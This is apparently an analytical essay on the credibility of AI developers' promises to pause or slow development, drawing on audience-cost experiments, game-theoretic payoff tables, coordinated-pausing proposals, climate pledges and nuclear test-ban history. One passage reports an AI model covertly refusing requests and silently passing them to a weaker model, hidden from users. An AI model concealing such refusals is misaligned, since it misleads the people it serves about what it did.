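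### Whether audiences really punish a broken word

A public promise binds the speaker only if an audience will punish a breach. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) offered the first direct evidence that voters do, from experiments inside public opinion surveys. Respondents reacted badly to a president who threatened to use force and then backed down. Of those who disapproved, 72 percent objected that he had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61 percent without the people who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation.

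An AI developer's promise of restraint is closer to a promise to stay out of a war than to a threat to enter one. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested how people react when a president breaks either kind of commitment. They told 2,226 people about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the American president threatened to send troops and then did not, and in others he promised to stay out and then sent them. He lost support in both cases, but less for breaking the promise to stay out. Breaking a promise of restraint therefore seems to carry a penalty, though it may be smaller than the better-known research on threats would suggest.

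In some versions, Levy and colleagues also had the president explain that new information had changed his mind. This excuse reduced the penalty, but less so for the president who had promised to stay out. Frontier developers will usually have such an excuse, since a rival's release or an encouraging safety test is also new information, but they would probably still face part of the penalty.

The historical evidence is less encouraging. In 2012, Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and, in a passage that Quek quotes, found it hard to identify any in which audience costs "played much of a role at all". Quek also lists Snyder and Borghard's 2011 article among the research that leaves the evidence on costly signals mixed. But Levy and colleagues explain that the worst punishments seldom occur, because leaders who expect severe punishment for backing down will avoid making the threat.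 The surveys avoid that problem but measure only what people say about an imaginary president. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it fairly safe to say that people dislike leaders breaking their word, but it is much less clear that this dislike has made a government keep its word when the stakes were high.

Whether a promise is believable also depends on its audience. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found that people punish leaders both for threatening force and for being inconsistent, and that the size of the penalty depends heavily on the leader's own supporters. An audience that disliked a promise to begin with may be glad to see the speaker break it. Patell and Guest worry that American voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary if their country gained by it. They also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that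 audience costs can make assurances credible.

No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how people react when an AI company breaks a safety promise. The research on presidents and wars is the nearest substitute, but an imperfect one because companies do not have voters.

### Who could punish an AI company

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently than governments do. Much of the difference comes from their audiences. Staff, customers, investors and regulators can all hurt a frontier developer, but they have different information and do not all want restraint.

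Staff see more of what a laboratory does than anyone else. An engineer may know months before any outsider that a training run has begun. Staff also have leverage, because a laboratory would lose some of its ability to compete if its best researchers left. But the July letter called only for preparation, so we can't infer from its signatures how many employees would resign over a broken promise to slow down. Employees who own shares would also lose money if the company slowed down, and those with a duty of confidentiality may be unable to tell the public what they know.

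Customers could catch a company that released a model it had promised to withhold, because they can see when a product comes out and how it behaves. They can't see training, and they can miss a lot even in the product. When Anthropic released its Fable model in June 2026, it limited how much the model would help develop other AI systems. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic at first said these limits would be invisible, so users would not know when Fable had refused a request and passed it to a weaker model. A customer could not then tell whether the company was keeping a promise about the limits or had quietly dropped it. Even customers who could tell might prefer the more capable model.

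For investors, *c* could even be negative. If a developer breaks a promise of restraint and takes the lead, its shares may well rise. Investors would have reason to punish the breach if it exposed the company to lawsuits or a ban, or if they had bought the shares partly because they trusted its safety record. Investors also rely heavily on what the company tells them.

Unless a law lets them demand documents and impose fines, regulators have to rely on the same announcements as everyone else. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that they look for signals closely tied to robust assurances of good behaviour, since a company may also send signals that have little to do with how it will act. Regulators have difficulty learning what happened inside a company because the people best placed to know depend on it for their salaries. Embedded evaluators might help if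 companies gave them enough access and left them free to report what they found.

None of these audiences reliably has all three of a clear view of the company, a wish for restraint, and the power to enforce it. A developer may be sincere when it says its reputation is at stake, but its rivals would still have little idea how large *c* is.

### Five questions to ask of a promise

Rivals can't observe *c* directly, but they can look at the features of a promise that tend to raise or lower it.

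1. What specific act does the speaker promise? Anyone can recognise a breach of "we will not release this model before March". Two reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a company had developed AI responsibly.
2. By what date, or at what trigger, must it act? A speaker without a deadline can always say that it still intends to keep its word.
3. Who outside the organisation can check? A promise about a public release needs no inspector, whereas a promise about training or internal use is almost impossible to verify without access.
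4. What would a breach cost, and who would impose the cost? It has to outweigh what the speaker would gain by racing at that moment, which may be far more than it stood to gain when it made the promise.
5. Who can revoke the promise? If the speaker can rewrite it alone, the penalty for breaking it can be no greater than the penalty for rewriting it first.

A promise can meet most of these criteria and fail the last. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The act was specific, the trigger was clear, and anyone could check by reading the policy. According to *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, but the version of the policy then in force did not publicly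 define ASL-4. Anthropic had written the policy and could change it.

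## Promises that bind only if others join

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that keeps a unilateral promise while its rival races gets a payoff of 0, and a larger penalty for breach only makes the promise harder to abandon. The developer can avoid this by making its promise conditional on the rival's restraint. If the rival races, the promise lapses, and the developer can also race and get 2.

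### Assurance contracts

Economists have studied conditional promises as a way to pay for things that everyone can use. In an *assurance contract*, people pledge money towards a shared project, and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a stated total. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) that, under certain assumptions about how people reason, self-interested contributors will fund a worthwhile project if they get their money back when the total falls short.

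Suppose ten households each value a footbridge at £150, and the bridge costs £1,000. The organiser asks each household to sign for £100, and the contract takes effect only if all ten sign. If the other nine sign, the last household gains £50 by signing and nothing by refusing. If any of the other nine refuses, the last household gains nothing either way. Signing can't leave a household worse off, but a household that expects a neighbour to refuse has no reason to sign, so the project can still fail.

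In 1998 Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the *dominant assurance contract*. The organiser promises to pay each signer a small sum, say £5, if too few people sign. A household that signs now gets £5 if a neighbour refuses and £50 if everyone signs, so signing is better whatever the neighbours do. If the organiser has judged the value of the bridge correctly, all ten households sign and the organiser pays nothing.

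This example depends on the rule that everyone must sign. If nine signatures were enough, a household that expected nine others to sign could keep its money and still use the bridge. Requiring all ten removes that temptation but also lets any one household block the project.

Two AI developers could sign a similar contract to restrain themselves that takes effect only if both sign. Signing would be worth 4 to a developer if its rival also signed and 2 if it did not, while refusing would always be worth 2. But the organiser of the footbridge can hold the money in advance, whereas a developer has to keep to the contract month after month. It could sign, wait for its rival to slow down, and then race in secret.

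Another problem is that Tabarrok's bonus could reward insincere offers to pause. A government might reward developers that offered to pause but found no partners, for instance by giving them preference in its contracts. A developer that was sure some rival would refuse could then collect the reward without meaning to pause.

### A penalty for racing alone

The contract therefore still needs a penalty for breach. Let *c* again be the size of the penalty, but suppose a developer pays it only if it races while its rival restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payoffs become:

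| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The developer races | 5 − *c* | 2 |

If the rival restrains, the developer gets 4 by restraining and 5 − *c* by racing, so joint restraint is stable if the penalty *c* is above 1. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining, however large *c* is, so joint racing is also stable. When *c* is 2, racing alone yields 3 and the payoff table is the same as the assurance game's.

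A conditional penalty thus makes restraint worthwhile only for a developer that trusts its rival enough. The developer will restrain if it believes the probability *p* that its rival will restrain is greater than 2/(1 + *c*). This threshold is two thirds when *c* is 2, one half when *c* is 3, and one fifth when *c* is 9. An unconditional penalty above 2 would make restraint the better choice at any level of confidence, but it would also leave the developer with a payoff of 0 if its rival had made no such promise.

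These figures hold only if every breach is detected. If only half are detected, a developer that races alone expects to lose *c*/2, so *c* must be above 2 to keep joint restraint stable. If only one in ten is detected, *c* must be above 10. Secrecy also lets a developer that broke its promise claim that it thought its rival had already started racing, in which case the promise no longer applied.

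### Four forms of coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett described in 2023 how a conditional pause among AI companies might work. Under their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the result and pause similar work. The model's developer then contains it, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. A discovery about a model therefore triggers the pause, and a company may have to pause because a rival's model failed a test.

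They describe four ways to run the scheme, which differ in who watches for breaches and what a breach would cost.

| Form | Who checks that developers pause | What pushes them to comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally, though staff may blow the whistle | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Penalties in a contract | The developers together |
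| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | Each developer's agreement with the auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | Administrative fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start, because nobody has to negotiate a contract or pass a law. But money, prestige or national interest may outweigh public pressure, and developers that run their own tests can design them so that their models pass. A pausing agreement adds a definite penalty for not pausing, although a developer could still decide to race and accept the penalty. Such an agreement between competitors might also break antitrust law.

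Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor particularly promising. A single auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and would have enough access to detect some breaches, so the penalty could be smaller. Companies might refuse to give one organisation that much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars. Each could choose its own auditor instead, but Alaga and Schuett warn that a lagging developer might then try to trigger a pause to catch up.

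Legal requirements would cover companies that refused to join any agreement. They would also turn the scheme into a coordination mechanism, whereas the voluntary version has no formal checks or penalties. Alaga and Schuett treat the voluntary version as an intermediate step and would prefer any of the other three versions.

### A pledge for individual researchers

A 2026 proposal would apply the condition to people instead of companies. Researchers would promise to pause work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at all the frontier developers promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or keep working but only on safety projects. The suggested developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The number of signatures required and the length of the pause are left open, and researchers would first be surveyed about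 what they might accept.

A researcher who walked out alone would risk their career without slowing anything down. Under the pledge, nobody would have to act until enough people had signed to make a difference. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, so signers could tell when the threshold was close and prepare for it.

The website would hide the names of the signers and their companies, because signing carries risks even if the stoppage never happens. A foreign researcher in the United States who lost a job could have only 60 days to find another employer willing to sponsor a visa, and researchers in China might attract the state's attention. But the organisers would have to confirm that each signer worked at a frontier developer, and the proposal includes no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

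Anonymity would also weaken the pledge once the trigger was met. If colleagues did not know who had signed, they could not blame a signer who stayed at work, so *c* would be close to zero. The organisers might collect names in confidence and publish them only when enough people had signed, but signers would then have to trust them to keep the list safe and to judge correctly whether the trigger had been met.

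Even a well-supported stoppage might not last long enough. One objection to the proposal is that less cautious developers were probably only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need their researchers too. The pledge may also weaken over time, since a walkout matters less as AI systems do more of the research.

### What Anthropic said in June 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, a post published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. They said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", which is a stronger position than the post took.

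Anthropic went further in the post when it described what it would do itself: "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause." It set two conditions. First, systems would have to exist that let developers verify that others around the world had really slowed or stopped, and that prevented a bad actor from secretly jumping ahead. Second, other developers "at or near the frontier" would then have to slow down or pause verifiably.

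Anthropic therefore did more than support having the option to pause, but it did not promise to pause. "We expect that we would" is a forecast of its own behaviour, which could prove wrong without Anthropic breaking a promise. Favaro and Clark also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they specified none of these. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai understood the pause as conditional, collective and subject to verification, so the qualifications were clear to at least some readers in China.

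The post was firmer about preparation. It said the Anthropic Institute would research the systems a credible pause needs, help build them, and hold discussions with policymakers and other AI companies in the following months. Those promises don't depend on any rival, and outsiders can at least check whether the discussions took place.

The conditions will be hard to meet. Favaro and Clark noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carried on while others paused could take the lead. In the payoff table, the first point means a low chance of detection and the second a high payoff for racing alone, and both raise the penalty needed to keep joint restraint stable. They also said that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, and that we don't have that long with AI.

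### What laboratory heads say about stopping together

On 11 July 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's headquarters to demand a firmer statement. They wanted the chief executive of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

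Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came fairly close to making such a promise in January 2026, when an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country also paused. He said he thought so. His answer was about what he would advocate and did not commit Google to anything.

In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could pace its development, perhaps alongside several other laboratories, though some might not agree, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote around the same time that companies should be "coordinating to slow down future development as needed". Later that month, Altman wrote on X, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*.

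Amodei had already made the same distinction on 12 September, when he proposed three steps and unilaterally committed Anthropic only to the first, embedded evaluators. The second was common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. On 30 November he rejected a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

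A pause that included everyone would answer only the first of Amodei's three reasons. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, first asked Amodei to say plainly, if he believes it, that he would welcome an indefinite pause "if and only if it included all relevant parties", and otherwise to say that his other two reasons are enough by themselves. On 2 December, thezvi was still waiting for that statement.

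Some people who want a pause think the condition should apply only after it begins. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The United States would accept the disadvantages of pausing alone for a while to give China more convincing evidence than a statement.

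Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether even a mutual pause would hold. One argued that China has more reason to accept a deal now, while it is behind in computing power, than it will in two years. Another replied that China might start cheating years into the agreement, and that the United States could by then have lost most of its lead, even if it caught the cheating quickly.

### The European Union's 30 percent offer

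In March 2007, European Union leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to make the cut 30 percent if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries also contributed adequately.

The best chance of triggering the offer came at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. The United States offered to cut emissions to about 17 percent below 2005 levels, or only about 4 percent below 1990 levels, subject to legislation that the Senate never passed. Japan offered 25 percent below 1990 levels, but only if all major economies joined a fair agreement. Australia also kept its more ambitious targets conditional on what others did. Several governments were therefore waiting for one another, and each could keep waiting without breaking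 its pledge.

The EU concluded that other countries had not done enough and kept its target at 20 percent. Governments had never agreed how to measure a "comparable" effort, although the European Commission had suggested criteria such as national income per person and emissions per unit of output. The EU also judged for itself whether others had met the condition, and some member states, notably Poland, opposed the higher target.

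The condition still kept the EU from moving to a 30 percent cut after the estimated cost had fallen. In May 2010 the Commission estimated that, because of the recession, a 20 percent cut would cost €48 billion a year by 2020 instead of the €70 billion it had expected. A 30 percent cut would cost €81 billion, not much more than European governments had originally been prepared to pay for 20 percent. The British, French and German environment ministers argued for moving to 30 percent anyway, without success.

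Emissions in the 27 countries that now make up the EU were about 24 percent below their 1990 level in 2019, and about 31 percent below it in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy. The EU comfortably kept its unilateral promise and roughly reached the conditional figure, though it was never bound by it. Few countries, if any, seem to have raised their own targets to trigger the offer.

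### Whether an untriggered promise reveals anything

The argument for conditional promises is that they let a developer show what it wants at little risk, since it remains free to race if its rivals do. If several developers turn out to want the same thing, each has better evidence that it is in an assurance game. The argument against them is that a developer can make a generous-sounding promise it will never have to keep, by choosing a condition that nobody could meet.

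Which argument is right depends largely on how likely the condition is to be met. Suppose a developer secretly values a race at 2 and a joint pause at 1, and would gain good publicity worth 0.1 by promising to pause if others do. If the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough to make the developer keep it, the developer loses 1 when the others join. It will therefore make the promise only if it thinks the chance of their joining is below 10 percent. At 5 percent, developers that want a pause and developers that don't would both make the promise, so their rivals would learn nothing from it. At 50 percent, only a developer that wanted the pause would make it.

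A promise that binds only if everyone joins has a small chance of taking effect. If each of the seven companies in the researchers' proposal had an 80 percent chance of joining, and each decided independently, all seven would join only 21 percent of the time. With three companies, all would join 51 percent of the time. In practice one company's decision would influence the others, but several influential people have already declined. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that competition and liability gave each company enough reason to act on safety on its own, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

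Such predictions can also be self-serving. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* calls it "an awfully convenient belief" for laboratory heads to insist that coordination could never happen. A developer that says so has an excuse not to test the claim, and if all of them say so, each has less reason to make an offer that might disprove it.

When a conditional promise is very easy to make, refusing to make it may be more informative than making it. An executive who won't say "we would stop if everyone did" may not want to stop even then, so Alexander's question is worth asking. But rivals can't be sure, because a company preparing to sell shares may be refusing because it doesn't want to frighten investors.

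A developer could make its conditional promise more informative by choosing a condition that might be met. For example, Anthropic could promise to observe Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days, starting on a fixed date, if OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to do the same and to let an outside evaluator check. Both companies could accept within weeks, so Anthropic would have to be prepared to keep its promise.

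## Vague wording and escape clauses

Few promises about AI are as exact as a 60-day wait that starts on a fixed date and has an outside evaluator to check it. Most leave something open, and each gap gives the speaker a different excuse for not keeping the promise.

### What a promise can leave open

A promise can be vague about the promised action. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before going further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of what people can. "Collaborate" could mean anything from a monthly phone call to a merger of research teams.

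The *trigger* can be vague too. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would aim to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level described in the company's safety framework and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A test can help settle whether a model has reached that level, but whether the remaining risk is "material" is a matter of opinion.

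Some texts give no date. In its November call for limits on superintelligence, for instance, OpenAI didn't say when the first limit would apply. Amodei was more exact on the same day, saying that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts.

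Finally, a text may not name an independent *judge*. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. This gap makes the others worse because a company that judges its own conduct can interpret even clear words loosely, whereas courts have given fairly definite meanings to words like "reasonable".

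### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

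OpenAI's Charter makes a drastic offer to give up the race to a rival, and it uses the word "commit". The conditions that trigger the offer are much less firm. The rival must have the right values, enough concern for safety, a lead over OpenAI, and a good chance of reaching AGI soon. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it does not specify who judges a project's values or estimates its chances.

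Although the trigger is a numerical probability, a better-than-even chance of success, events can hardly confirm whether it was met. Suppose one forecaster gives a rival project a 55 percent chance of success within two years, which would meet the trigger, and another gives it 45 percent, which would not. If the project then succeeds, an observer who had trusted both equally should be only 55 percent confident that the first forecaster was right. Even this weak evidence would arrive only after the project had built AGI and no longer needed OpenAI's help.

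Unless OpenAI announced that a rival had passed the threshold, it could always reply that its own estimate of the rival's chances was 45 percent, that the rival cared too little about safety, or that OpenAI was still ahead. Even after such an announcement, the company would keep some discretion, because the two-year test is only "typical" and the promised agreements might never be concluded. The clause is also less likely to apply the harder OpenAI races, since a company that stays ahead has no leading rival to assist. It is therefore very hard to see how an outsider could have proved a breach.

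OpenAI could have made its promise clearer with a few more sentences. It could have asked three outside forecasters to publish estimates every January, and promised to open talks within 30 days if two of them went above 50 percent for the same project. The forecasters might be wrong, but everyone would know whether the promise applied.

The clause still helped OpenAI's reputation somewhat. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no such promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But in November 2026 OpenAI's *Safety* page still linked to the Charter. In his essay, Altman promises openness about when, how and why operating principles change, but he never mentions the clause. So outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has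 withdrawn the promise, let alone whether it has broken it.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Careful drafting can't remove every kind of vagueness. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be to become catastrophic, just as nobody knows exactly how much warming would trigger a climate catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about such a threshold affects promises.

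In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and give any number of them to the group. Every chip given earned each member €0.05. If the group gave too few chips, each member lost a large sum, €15 in the basic version. Before giving anything, the students proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, knowing that neither was binding.

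In half the groups the students knew they needed 150 chips. In the rest, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether students knew the size of the loss or only that it would lie between €10 and €20.

| What students knew | Average proposal | Average total pledged | Average total given | Groups that avoided disaster |
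|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but gave about half as much. With a known threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged, and the two failures each came from one person who fell far short. With an unknown threshold, 82 percent of those who knew the size of the loss gave less than they had pledged, as did 75 percent of those who didn't.

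The payoffs explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students will give 135 chips between them, the last 15 chips cost the tenth student €6 and save that student €15, so keeping the pledge pays. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip above 100 cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the giver. Together with the usual €0.05, the giver gets back €0.20 per chip, but an expensive chip costs €1, even though it is worth €2 to the ten students together. Uncertainty about the threshold turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

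Later work suggests that cooperation doesn't require perfect knowledge. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports the worst results when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was, and AI developers probably don't know this either. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so warnings of an unknown danger may still help.

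A company can write an exact capability level into its safety framework, but a model that passes that level doesn't automatically cause a disaster, so the level doesn't work like the 150 chips. People have to attach a consequence to it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it and so made joining worthwhile as long as others joined.

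### Whether review makes up for weak promises

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, governments choose their own targets and submit to review. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a similar arrangement with 195 students in groups of five. Each group had 100 chips. If it contributed 50 or fewer, every member was certain to lose €20, and the chance of that loss fell steadily to zero as the total rose from 50 to 100. Each group set a target, its members made non-binding pledges, and then they contributed in two rounds.

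In some groups, the students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end. Everyone saw the average grades, which had no effect on earnings.

Review raised students' ambitions more than it changed their behaviour. Students who expected grades after the pledges or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher than students without review, who proposed 79 on average. Pledges also rose, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Grading after the pledges or between rounds had no significant effect on what students gave. Grading at the end had the largest effect, raising contributions by 19 percent and lowering the average chance of disaster from 84 to 62 percent, but even this difference could have been due to chance.

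At every stage, students also gave themselves better grades than the others gave them. At the end, they rated themselves 2.4 on average and received 3.6, on a scale where lower is better. Missing information can't explain the gap, since they could all see exactly what everyone had contributed. A developer that assesses its own safeguards in private can more easily overrate them. But bad grades had no consequences for the students, and an AI reviewer whose findings could lose a company customers might have more influence.

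### When vague wording helps

Vague wording makes a commitment easier to sign. The employees' letter of July 2026 would probably have lost many of its signatures if it had named a date and a speed limit. Governments likewise agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" without saying how much warming was dangerous. In 2009 they settled on 2°C. This is the best example in favor of signing first and tightening later, but the tightening took 17 years, and the voluntary cuts that countries offered made it almost certain that they would miss the goal.

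Vague wording and escape clauses also leave companies room to learn. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that developers may update their policies as they understand the risks better. Altman gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The company was nervous about releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and he now calls this "a misplaced worry". A binding promise never to release such models would have burdened OpenAI and protected the public from very little. But a company can also underestimate a risk, and it can't take back weights it has released.

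Vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. Suppose a developer would lose 3 units in the payoff table if its audience agreed that it had broken its promise, but the wording is so loose that the audience would agree only 40 percent of the time. The expected penalty is then 1.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sees an even chance of its rival racing will keep its promise only if the expected penalty is above 1.5, so this developer will race. If clearer wording raised the chance of agreement to 60 percent, the expected penalty would be 1.8 and the developer would hold back.

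Vague promises are therefore most useful in an assurance game, where a developer mainly needs to know that others share its general aim. They are least useful when each developer would gain most by being the only one to race, because restraint then depends on a penalty. The reason for the vagueness also matters. In *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg treat a pledge's ambiguity as the sum of structural uncertainty (roughly, what a government can't know) and strategic ambiguity (what it would rather not say). A developer in 2026 may not know which safeguards a much more capable model will need, so it has some excuse for an inexact trigger, but much less for failing to say who will decide and by when.

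### Escape clauses

Some vague wording serves as an escape clause. Under the April 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

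Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 update as the current framework, and none of the company's safety posts between 7 October and 9 November included a replacement.

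An escape clause of this kind can make a promise easier to believe. It spares the developer from holding back alone, as the condition in a conditional promise does, so a smaller penalty can be enough to make the developer keep its word. A company that knows it would weaken its safeguards after a rival's release is also more honest if it says so beforehand.

OpenAI's escape clause works only if the company can't use it when its conditions aren't met. Outsiders can see a rival's release, but they may not be able to tell whether its safeguards are "comparable", and OpenAI decides that for itself. The test of overall risk is even looser, because once one dangerous model is available, a company can argue that a second adds little risk, and that argument gets easier to make with each further release.

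The promise to stay more protective than the rival also sets only a weak minimum. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still keep the promise. If every developer adopted the same clause, all the others could drop to just above the level of the least careful one.

The requirement to admit the change publicly is the most valuable part of the clause, because it lets staff, customers and regulators know when to object. The clause would be stronger if OpenAI also had to publish its evidence about the rival and let an outsider confirm it before weakening anything. As written, the clause is more honest than an absolute promise that nobody believes, but it leaves the decision to OpenAI, which would gain from using it.

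A company that can rewrite its whole policy hardly needs an escape clause. Google DeepMind published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026. A review of the latest, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement, partly because of a stricter security standard, but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Version 3.1 was also the only one published without a press release. The company could have weakened the standard in the same way, and fewer people would have noticed than if it had been required to announce that it was using an escape clause.

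## Whether rivals follow a unilateral first step in arms control and science

Long before AI developers did so, governments announced restraint in the hope that a rival would copy them. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan for this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, and intended it to reverse an arms race.

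A country takes a unilateral first step by announcing a conciliatory measure and carrying it out without waiting for an agreement. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that the step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country's security, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary answers with a comparable step, the first country takes a bigger one. If it doesn't, the first country can reverse its step. When Osgood discussed the idea with Harvard students in October 1961, one example was withdrawing from some foreign bases. According to The Harvard Crimson (1961), their working definition of such a step was a peaceful act that "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side".

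GRIT makes going first less risky by splitting restraint into small steps. In the payoff table, a developer that holds back loses 2 units if its rival races. If it can divide its restraint into ten equal steps and stop when the first goes unanswered, it loses only 0.2. But a developer that means to race can also accept a loss of 0.2, so a small step does little to prove an intention to hold back. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, draw nearly the opposite lesson from three American and Soviet cases. They advise a state that wants a response to choose steps that require a substantial sacrifice and are hard to reverse.

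### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1963

In August 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate a suspension of nuclear tests, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from when the talks began, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. By November all three had stopped. In an oral history archived by ADST (2016), an American participant doubted that the Soviets had ever wanted the permanent ban they had been demanding. He thought they pressed for it knowing that the United States would refuse.

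No inspectors monitored the suspension. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were harder to pick up, and the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes this to fear that inspectors would discover how far Moscow had exaggerated its stock of deliverable weapons. The promises also weakened with time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

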